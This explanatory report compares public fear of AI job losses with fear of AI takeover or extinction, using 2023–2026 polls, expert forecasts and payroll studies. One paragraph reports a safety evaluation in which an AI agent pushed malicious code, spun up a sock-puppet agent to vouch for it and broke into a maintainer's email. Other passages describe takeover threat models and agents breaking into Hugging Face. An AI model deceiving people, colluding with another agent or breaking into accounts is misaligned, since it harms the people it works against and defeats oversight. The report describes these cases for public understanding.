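# Why people fear present AI job disruption more than larger near-future AI risks

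## The two fears being compared

People have two main fears about artificial intelligence (AI). One is about what AI is already doing to paid work, especially programming, writing and illustration. The other is that more capable AI could harm whole societies within years, or even kill everyone. Many people worry about jobs and think less about catastrophe. This seems odd, since extinction would be far worse than losing a job. The pattern may be weakening, as by autumn 2026 most Americans told pollsters that they feared the larger risks too.

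Whether people fear present job disruption from AI more than larger near-future risks, and whether that would be odd, depends on which harms are compared and what counts as fear.

### Job disruption and the larger risks

Job disruption means the loss of work, pay, commissions or entry-level openings that people attribute to AI. For example, an illustrator who used to draw twelve book covers a year for one publisher might now draw five because the publisher makes the other seven with an image generator. The definition includes losses that people wrongly attribute to AI, because the subject here is their fear. If the publisher had actually cut the covers because of poor sales and the illustrator mistakenly blamed the software, an economist would not count the loss as AI job disruption, but her fear of AI would be just as real.

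The larger risks are society-wide harms from more capable AI, such as loss of human control, misuse that kills huge numbers of people, or human extinction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes loss of control as advanced AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". This could happen by accident or because someone chose to release such a system. It could also happen gradually, as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

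An AI takeover is the starkest example. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes at length from a lecture by Paul Christiano, who invented a standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth, as humans do now. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

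Existential risks are the subset of larger risks that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. An AI-designed pathogen that killed two million people would be a larger risk but not an existential one. An AI takeover would probably be existential even if everyone survived, since Christiano expects it to end human self-determination either way.

Researchers set very different thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe, so a probability of "AI catastrophe" means little without its definition. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about harms causing, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If organizations and governments carried on as usual, the experts put the chance of such a harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% by 2030. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting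 Major Risks from AI* (2026) used a far higher threshold: more than a tenth of the world's people dying within five years. Its median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe of that size a 1% chance by 2030, assuming rapid AI progress. The two panels had different members, but they were also judging very different events, since the second study's death threshold was several hundred times higher.

Mass unemployment is hard to assign to either fear. Saeri's experts gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, even if governments and companies took sensible precautions. But a wave of layoffs could reach the $100 billion threshold for catastrophic harm without killing anyone, because that sum is small beside the annual wage bill of a large economy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classifies labour-market impacts as systemic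 risks and loss of control as a malfunction. It is sensible to keep them separate, because job losses are job disruption at any scale.

### Why "near-future"

Advances in AI in late 2026 gave mathematicians both fears, of present job disruption and of larger near-future risks, within a few weeks. On September 8 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard questions in mathematics. As many as 10,000 AI agents, programs that plan and carry out work on their own, reportedly worked on it together. On October 6 the company released hundreds more AI-generated manuscripts. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) describes younger colleagues wondering whether a career in the field still makes sense.

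Agents have also deceived people to finish a task. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a lecture in which Christiano described a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. An agent running Anthropic's Claude model posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub. When the project's human maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request. It also broke into the maintainer's email. This was far from a takeover, but it was a small example of an AI system treating a person as an obstacle.

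The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence, meaning AI that far outstrips human experts, by 2030. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic abilities to learn. So a person can consistently think that the larger risks are close and that most office jobs are safe for now.

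The warnings about near-future risk came at the Hinton Lectures, held in Toronto on November 9–11, 2026. The host, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told the audience that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He compared the problem to asking a five-year-old to supervise an extremely tough adult. Christiano, the lecturer, opened with the claim he considered most important, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He put the odds at roughly a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible, and saw meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months.

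A week later, Christiano said in an interview that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers race ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. This second figure is a forecast of AI's capabilities, not of a takeover, since people might keep control of a superintelligence. One reason he changed his mind was that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

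Many experts expect a much longer wait. The best evidence is Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel survey from April and May 2026. To meet the survey's demanding test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a commercial system must beat nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the desk work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039.

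The survey predates the autumn's results, and there were already signs that the panel was underestimating AI progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, a preview of one Anthropic model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

More recent disagreement is narrower, at least among people who follow the field closely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a late-November discussion hosted by Patel (2026), two participants estimated the chance of an "intelligence explosion" before 2029. In this scenario, AI would speed up AI research until AI surpassed any human expert. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, put it above 50%. Erdil's median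 date for full automation is 2040. Erdil and Kokotajlo both thought that even the lower figure called for a serious plan.

Klainerman is more sceptical than either. He considers predictions that AGI will soon kill everyone irresponsible, and argues that today's systems improve only towards goals people have set for them. The Singapore Consensus, published in August, also judged that current capabilities were insufficient for a loss of control, though it too came before the autumn. The label "near-future" is therefore contested. It fits Christiano's three years easily and the panel's 2050 less well, although 2050 is still within the working life of an illustrator starting out today.

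### The statement of May 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, according to Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. The signers included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Warnings about AI and extinction were much older, but in this one the people building the technology compared its dangers to two that everyone recognized, which let the public make the same comparison.

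The sentence was deliberately short because, according to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. Because it was so short, the signatories did not commit to a date or probability, so a person could agree with every word and still expect the danger in a century, if at all.

The one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk did not mention jobs. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, called for the world to address immediate harms and extinction risk together, but his examples of immediate harms were malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment. Critics later argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from damage AI was already doing, and researchers came to include job losses among the present harms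 they contrasted with extinction risk.

By late 2026, both fears were ordinary topics of conversation. *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026), written to prepare readers for Thanksgiving arguments with an uncle, included debates about whether AI would start improving itself in 2027 and whether it would destroy millions of jobs.

### Five things "fearing more" can mean

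Suppose someone says that people fear job disruption more than an AI takeover. This could be a claim about any of five things:

- **Judged likelihood** is how probable a person thinks an outcome is.
- **Judged severity** is how bad they think it would be if it happened.
- **Worry** is how concerned they say they are.
- **Issue priority** is where they rank a problem among all public problems. Pollsters also call this issue salience.
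- **Willingness to act** is what they would actually do about it, from signing a petition to changing their vote.

The illustrator with five covers left shows how far these can come apart. Her answers are invented, but there is nothing strange about them.

| Measure | Job disruption | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Judged likelihood, next ten years | 90%; it has already started | 5% |
| Judged severity | Bad; she would have to retrain | The worst thing she can imagine |
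| Worry, out of ten | 8; she thinks about it most days | 6; mostly after reading the news |
| Issue priority | Fourth, behind rent, health care and war | Eleventh |
| Willingness to act | Low; complaining might cost her the last five covers | Higher; she would join a march |

The same person may rank job disruption above an AI takeover on likelihood, worry and issue priority, but below it on severity and willingness to act. Two polls that measure fear differently could therefore both be right while reaching opposite conclusions about which one that person fears more.

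Professional risk managers set priorities roughly by multiplying likelihood by severity, but the result here depends on how severity is measured. If it is the number of people harmed, a 5% chance of an AI takeover that harms eight billion people far outweighs a 90% chance of one ruined career. If someone instead rates severity from one to ten, they might give job disruption a seven and the takeover a ten. Job disruption then scores 6.3 and the takeover 0.5, because the scale stops at ten and so can't rate the takeover much higher than job disruption.

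This problem also arises in real surveys. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that Americans, using ten-point scales, rated AI's existential risks as less likely than its immediate harms but about equal in impact. Respondents may have seen the impacts as similar, or the top of the scale may have kept them from rating existential risks higher. Hoes and Gilardi had already begun asking about likelihood and impact separately, because an item in their first study, on what AI might "cause or be capable of causing", seemed to mix the two.

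Experts' rankings also depend on how the question is asked. Saeri's panel ranked the risk of overreliance on AI and its unsafe use 20th of 24 by severity, but eighth when members picked the three risks that most concerned them. Part of this difference may be an artefact of the method, since members rated severity only within their own expertise but chose their top concerns from the whole list.

The widest gap in public opinion may be between how much people worry about AI and how high they rank it among public problems. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) cite polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, yet people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. They also argue that years of extinction warnings have not produced a mass movement. They write as campaigners looking for messages that mobilize people,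 so they care most about willingness to act, which does not show whether people believe the warnings.

### Four explanations

Where people do fear job disruption more, there are four main explanations. One is that people give an outcome less weight the later they expect it. Another is that they fear most what they can picture or have experienced themselves. A third is that they underestimate how quickly AI is improving and avoid anything that reminds them of death. The fourth is that they are making no mistake, because it is reasonable to worry more about a harm that is already here and that they can do something about.

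## How worried people are about each, from 2023 to 2026

Americans are much more likely to worry that AI will replace human jobs than that it will end the human race. A still smaller share of workers worry about losing their own job. The clearest comparison comes from YouGov (2026), because it covered all three outcomes in one survey. The polling company questioned 1,099 adult US citizens from an online panel between March 31 and April 2, 2026.

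| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decline of human oversight in decision-making | 57% | 23% | 80% |
| The replacement of human jobs | 45% | 31% | 76% |
| The creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 28% | 72% |
| The end of the human race on Earth | 18% | 27% | 45% |
| Losing one's own job, hours or salary (workers only) | 14% | 22% | 36% |

The 31-point gap between job replacement and extinction is far too large to be sampling error. But job replacement ranked 11th among the 15 possible effects of AI that YouGov listed, by the share of people who were very concerned. Deepfakes (realistic fake video and audio) ranked first, at 63%.

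Two other items on the list are closer to the larger risks, and people worried about them roughly as much as about jobs. Neither item matches those risks exactly. For example, a "decline of human oversight" might make one person think of an AI takeover and another of a bank that lets software refuse loans. Still, the answers suggest that the low figure is specific to extinction, and that people do not dismiss every danger from more capable AI.

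The comparison has some flaws. YouGov showed each person a random ten of the 15 items, so only about 730 people answered the one on jobs, but it asked the whole sample about extinction in a separate question at the end. People were also less sure about extinction, with 18% choosing "not sure", compared with 8% for jobs.

### Jobs in general and one's own job

The most widely quoted figure on jobs comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults on June 22–28, 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Pew asked whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs, or not much difference in the US over the next 20 years, and 71% said fewer, up from 64% in August 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs in each year.

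The 71% of Americans who answered "fewer jobs" were forecasting the next two decades, so some of them may expect no losses before 2040. They also may not be worried, since a person could expect fewer jobs and look forward to the free time. Twenty years is much longer than the three years in which Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover, so some of what looks like fear of present job disruption is about a more distant future than the one in the starkest warnings.

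Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a faster rise in pessimism about jobs. In its telephone poll of 1,397 adults on March 19–23, 2026, 70% thought AI was likely to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. The question set no time limit.

People are much less worried about their own jobs. Among the 800 workers in Quinnipiac's March sample, 30% were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. Almost half were not concerned at all. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out in it.

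There may be some wishful thinking in this, but both answers can be right. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be correct, and so would nine in ten of the workers who thought their own job was safe. Most people also have no personal reason for alarm so far. In YouGov's spring survey, 74% said that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost a job, hours or salary because of AI, and only 2% said it had happened to them. The general public's fear about AI and jobs is therefore mostly about the future and about other people.

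Young adults have become more pessimistic. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that the share of under-30s expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years. In Quinnipiac's March poll, Generation Z was the most pessimistic generation, with 81% expecting fewer opportunities. In a CBS News survey on May 13–15, 2026, most people of all ages expected AI to reduce jobs, but younger people were somewhat less likely to expect this than older people. Because polls taken within a few months of each other found opposite age differences, they don't support a firm conclusion about age.

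### Human survival in the autumn polls

By September 2026, most Americans said they were concerned about the larger risks when pollsters asked. The highest share was the 73% who were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned. That figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second release under that title, published on September 30.

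That is 28 points higher than YouGov's 45% in the spring. Real change may account for part of the difference, but the pollsters also asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked about a threat to human survival, which people might overcome, while YouGov asked about "the end of the human race". Quinnipiac also interviews people by telephone, and only about 2% gave no opinion, whereas 18% of YouGov's respondents clicked "not sure". Leaving out everyone without an opinion raises the figures to 74% and 55% and narrows the gap to about 20 points.

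The news site Politico asked how large the risk is rather than how concerned people are. Its pollster, Public First, surveyed 2,064 adults online on September 13–15. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. The question was about AI eventually destroying humanity, so it has the same weakness as Pew's question on jobs. It doesn't separate people who expect the danger next year from those who expect it in 2150.

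In the same week, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. This worry is broader than extinction because it includes smaller harms, such as an AI agent shutting down one hospital.

Quinnipiac also asked people to choose which of two dangers concerned them more. 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Someone terrified of both could pick only one, so the result doesn't show that a majority dismisses loss of control. It also doesn't show that the 52% were more concerned about a small or present-day harm, because misuse that kills huge numbers of people is one of the larger risks.

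Worry about misuse was already common a year earlier. Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) found that 63% of 2,000 adults surveyed on September 6–11, 2025 said AI could be used in dangerous ways "in the next few years", while 17% said no. This is one of the few polls with a near date in the question, but the wording suggested examples, including biological and nuclear weapons, and asked only whether such uses were possible.

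### What "concerned" can mean

When pollsters ask people how concerned they are about AI ending the human race, people can sensibly answer in at least two ways. They can say how concerned they are given the odds, or how concerned they would be if it happened. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could honestly answer "not very concerned", because it probably won't happen, or "very concerned", because everyone would die.

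Rethink Priorities, a research organization, pointed out this problem in April 2023 after YouGov's first results appeared, and added a third reading, how anxious people feel. It then surveyed 2,444 adults, asking separately about likelihood and everyday worry. Only 28% said they worried at least a fair amount in their daily lives about negative effects of any kind from AI. 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so for the next 50 years. In YouGov's polls that month, 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race.

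Putting a time limit in the question also changes the answers a lot. That same month, YouGov asked 1,000 citizens how likely AI was to end humanity, without giving a date, and 44% said at least somewhat likely. That is about twice Rethink Priorities' figure for the next 50 years, although the answer options also differed.

Other answers in the YouGov survey show that people's concern about a risk only loosely follows how likely they think it is. For example, 62% of people thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it, perhaps because some of them would welcome it. And while 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, 66% were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons, which is only one way it could happen. Naming a cause seems to make people more worried.

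The ambiguity probably inflates worry about extinction more than worry about jobs, since almost anyone would be very concerned if humanity were about to end. But it can't explain the whole figure. If everyone were answering the "if it happened" question, nearly 100% should be concerned. In spring 2026, 38% told YouGov that they were not very concerned or not concerned at all, so many people must have been considering how likely extinction was.

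But asking more directly about likelihood doesn't settle what people believe. YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo in October 2025, and Android Central's headline about the survey said that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. Yet 61% of respondents also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least one in ten must have said both. The two beliefs are compatible, because people could destroy humanity with an AI less intelligent than themselves, but probably few respondents had worked this out.

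In autumn 2026, 73% of people polled were concerned about human survival, but the share who expected a catastrophe may have been much smaller. When the magazine The Argument asked registered voters in late May and early June whether AI was likely to cause human extinction, 27% said yes, as Jain reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

### The trend since April 2023

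Trends are hard to establish because pollsters rarely keep asking the same question about AI for years, as Our World in Data notes. YouGov is an exception, having asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are about the possibility of AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". It has also repeatedly asked workers two questions, one about their own job and one about the number of jobs in their industry.

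| When YouGov asked | Concerned about the end of the human race | Workers concerned about their own job | Workers expecting fewer jobs in their industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | – | – |
| July 2023 | – | 35% | – |
| November 2023 | 43% | – | – |
| March 2024 | – | 35% | – |
| August 2024 | – | 34% | 48% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | – | – |
| March 2025 | 37% | – | – |
| June 2025 | 43% | 35% | 31% |
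| March–April 2026 | 45% | 36% | 41% |

The first poll, YouGov (2023), asked 20,810 adults about human extinction from AI on April 3, 2023. This was eight weeks before the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, so the statement can't have caused the worry. But just before asking about extinction, YouGov had asked about an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and quoted its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have frightened people. To check, YouGov ran a second poll on April 7–11 that asked about the pause after extinction and let people answer that it was impossible for AI to end humanity. One in ten chose that answer, but 46% were still concerned.

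Americans' worry about extinction from AI then declined for more than a year. YouGov (2023) found that 43% of 1,989 adults were concerned on November 20, 2023, about six months after the extinction statement. The lowest figure was 36%, which MarketingProfs reported from a survey of 1,110 adults conducted between November 27 and December 3, 2024. By spring 2026 worry had risen to 45%, almost exactly where it had been a month after GPT-4 came out, despite three years of rapid AI progress.

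YouGov surveyed 1,112 citizens on June 27–30, 2025, and found that concern about extinction had risen six points since March. The share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry had fallen from 48% to 31% since August 2024. But workers' concern about their own job was 35% in June 2025, the same as in July 2023, although people sometimes say that worry about jobs fell in 2025.

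Each of these surveys has a margin of error of about four points, so a change between two of them has a margin of nearly six. The six-point rise in spring 2025 barely exceeds that margin, and the two-point rise over the following nine months falls within it. The fall in workers' expectations was much larger, but it had partly reversed by spring 2026.

Pew's measure of general unease has been flat for longer. The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026, according to McClain and Park. The exception is adults under 30, whose concern rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026 and is now about as high as that of people in their thirties and forties.

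### Liberals and conservatives

Average concern was stable, but the political split grew. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, so conservatives were, if anything, slightly more worried. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share had risen 19 points among liberals and was about the same as in 2023 among conservatives.

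The split between Democrats and Republicans probably began before the summer of 2026. Between February 18 and March 1, YouGov asked 2,177 Americans about the chance that "a technology" would end the human race. Among Democrats, 46% were concerned, compared with 37% of Republicans. The question didn't name AI, and some of those concerned were surely thinking of nuclear weapons, but it seems likely that many had AI in mind.

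The gap between Democrats and Republicans looks wider when polls count only strong worry. In Politico's September poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The gap was wider on a broader question that YouGov asked on September 18–21, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious" (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). It is fair to say that worry crosses party lines, as Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) does, but Democrats worry more intensely.

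### Did the events of summer 2026 frighten people?

The September polls followed alarming news. Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had called for slower development of advanced AI, as had Elon Musk. At least some of this probably affected public opinion, and Quinnipiac's release presents the 73% as following warnings about rogue agents.

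But the timing alone doesn't prove it. Worry about extinction had been recovering since early 2025, well before the break-in. Other things happened around the same time, including OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement five days before Politico's pollster began its survey. The highest September figures also come from questions worded differently from YouGov's, so comparing them with the spring's 45% exaggerates any jump.

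Quinnipiac did ask one question both before and after the summer, and the answers barely changed. In March, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did. This isn't decisive, because someone could conclude from the break-in that AI threatens humanity and still be happy with their chatbot. But it suggests that the news didn't turn people against AI in general.

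The political split is another reason for caution, because conservatives could read about the same break-in as liberals but were no more worried in September than in 2023. They may have heard the news differently, since President Trump had played down the fears. Their worry may also have dipped in 2024 and then recovered, in which case the summer's events could have affected them too. To separate these possibilities, a pollster would have to question the same people before and after such an event, or show the news to a random half of a sample.

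Some evidence suggests that people's response to a warning depends on who gives it. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, tried to persuade people to take catastrophic risks seriously by citing warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found this message fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The firm also found that people supported its six proposed AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

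AI company leaders are poorly placed to warn the public about AI, since 74% of Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none. But only 26% of people in Politico's poll said that talk of AI killing humanity was marketing, and about half thought the leaders believed what they were saying. Someone can think Altman sincerely fears AI and still not trust him to build it.

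By the autumn, there was broad support for slowing AI development. Associated Press reported on October 8 that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause development because AI was already "good enough", while 31% preferred to continue. In Quinnipiac's poll, which offered more options, 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The same poll found that 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). Given Engagious's finding, though, support for such policies is a poor guide to how many people fear extinction, because someone worried only about jobs or deepfakes also has good reason to want a slowdown.

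### Britain

Britons are similarly gloomy about work. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), based on 2,000 people aged 16 and over, reports that seven in ten people in the UK were worried about AI's economic impacts, and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created. Nearly six in ten also agreed with Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. That is much sooner than Pew's 20 years, so Britons' worry about jobs can't all be about the distant future.

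In the UK, as in America, jobs have not always been the main worry. Public First (2024) found that 66% of UK adults thought AI was likely to increase unemployment, but respondents worried most about people using fake images or videos to damage someone's reputation.

Evidence on worry about extinction is more limited. YouGov (2023) recorded a ten-point rise in the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival, after six years of tracking the question. In the US, concern barely changed between April and November of that year, although the two questions differ too much to compare closely. In September 2026, after a week of warnings about AI, British worry was growing again, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

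Some Britons may find the two fears hard to separate. In the King's College London study, half of the public expected AI's impact to be worse than a normal recession, and one in five thought it would create civil unrest.

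## What programmers, writers and artists have lost and what they fear

In spring 2026, only 2% of Americans told YouGov they had lost a job, hours or pay because of AI. People in some occupations report far more losses: 39% of published novelists in the UK say generative AI has already reduced their income. If people fear job disruption because they have experienced it, programmers, writers and artists should fear it most. Their views on the larger risks are also useful, since many of them work with AI every day or compete with it.

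### Programmers

Programmers seem to like AI more than their jobs. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses from 169 countries to its *Developer Survey 2026*. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 62% felt favourable about using AI tools at work, but only 22% were happy in their jobs and 33% were unhappy. In 2025, 64% of the developers who answered the site's question about job threat said AI did not threaten their current job, down from 68% in 2024.

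Our World in Data warns in *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) that respondents to Stack Overflow's survey are volunteers, recruited mainly through the company's own website, blog and email list. Surveys of developers also miss many of the people who have left the field or never got into it, which is a bigger problem for measuring losses.

Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026), a survey conducted between July 5 and September 5, 2026, gives a better idea of how secure developers feel. About 26% thought it likely that they would have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control, and 50% thought it unlikely. Nearly one in ten had lost a job to layoffs in the previous nine months. Neither question mentioned AI, so the figures would also include developers affected by health problems or an employer's bankruptcy.

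That 26% is lower than the 79% of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), but the developers were predicting their own careers rather than jobs across the country.

Greif (2026), in *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026*, reports that job loss was the top answer when web developers in the State of Web Dev AI survey picked their biggest concerns from a list of general AI risks. The hosts of the podcast Syntax gave figures for two other answers, 45% for military use of AI and 40% for its environmental impact.

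People starting their careers may worry most. *AI is changing what it means to be a software developer* (Hale, November 2026) reported on a study in which junior developers feared for their long-term careers. Payroll records suggest that they have good reason to be afraid.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence of actual losses among employees comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, then compared employment growth across the groups since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

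Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people who held an exposed job in 2022, there are now 89, and there would be 110 if employment in exposed jobs had grown as fast as in the rest. The study's headline figure is this 19% shortfall, but only about half of it is an actual fall in employment, and the rest is growth that didn't happen in exposed jobs.

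In the study's first version, from August 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak. The 2026 pattern remained when the economists excluded computer occupations and technology firms, so it extends beyond programming.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. So the typical person harmed never got a first job, and therefore probably never filled in a survey for working developers. This may be one reason the surveys look less alarming than the payroll records. There is no sign of mass unemployment. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall.

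The comparison rules out some explanations other than AI. A general slump in hiring young people would also have hit jobs less exposed to AI, and a slump in particular occupations would also have hit their older workers. But something else that mainly hurt young people in exposed jobs could still be the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists attributed the study's original findings to interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains after they account for exposure to rate rises, and that it kept widening long after rates peaked.

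The three economists find it harder to dismiss education as an explanation, because the gap shrinks once they account for the education that each occupation requires. Perhaps something unrelated to AI is hurting young graduates, or perhaps AI is hurting them because it is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. The exposed and less exposed jobs had also begun to diverge somewhat before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. In their own 2026 summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the economists say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

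Payroll records also can't show why an employer stopped hiring. Greif repeats a reader's remark that you can lose your job even if AI can't do it, as long as your boss thinks it can. A firm that stops recruiting juniors because it expects better AI next year looks the same in the data as a firm whose AI already does their work.

Results from other countries are mixed. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in total headcount. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites other studies that found less hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the US and the UK.

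Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible. The French result broadly fits the American one, since in both countries the damage was to young people's hiring, not to overall employment. The Canadian result is harder to reconcile with the American one, because employment of young Americans in less exposed jobs grew. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

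### Novelists

Novelists are more pessimistic about their work than programmers. According to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 51% of published novelists think AI is likely to replace their work as fiction writers entirely, and 85% expect it to reduce their future income. Clementine Collett of the university's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy introduced the findings in November 2025 (*The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel*).

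The survey covered 258 novelists and 74 people who work elsewhere in publishing, according to The Bookseller. Even a random sample of that many novelists would have a margin of error of about six points, so "half" is a safer description than "most". The novelists' 51% isn't directly comparable with the 26% of developers who expect to have to change careers, because only the developers were asked about the next five years. The 51% could include novelists who expect AI to replace fiction writers in 2050 and feel safe until then.

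According to The Independent, the 39% of novelists who say AI has already reduced their income often mean income from other work that supports their writing. Suppose a novelist pays the rent by writing product descriptions, and a client emails to say it will use ChatGPT from now on. Another novelist, whose royalties have dropped, can only guess how many readers bought an AI-generated thriller instead. Both could truthfully say they believe AI has cost them money, but the first has much better evidence.

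Freelance job listings are better evidence of cause, because they show what clients did right after a new tool appeared. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found that after ChatGPT's release, posts on a large freelancing platform for the kinds of writing and coding that AI can easily automate fell by 21% compared with posts for more manual work. It is hard to think of another event that would have turned clients away from those jobs in particular within months. But the study covers only one platform and ends in 2023, and a fall in posts doesn't show how much income any one writer lost.

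### Illustrators and other artists

Demirci and colleagues found a similar fall for artists. After image generators became available, posts for image-creation jobs on the same platform fell by 17%.

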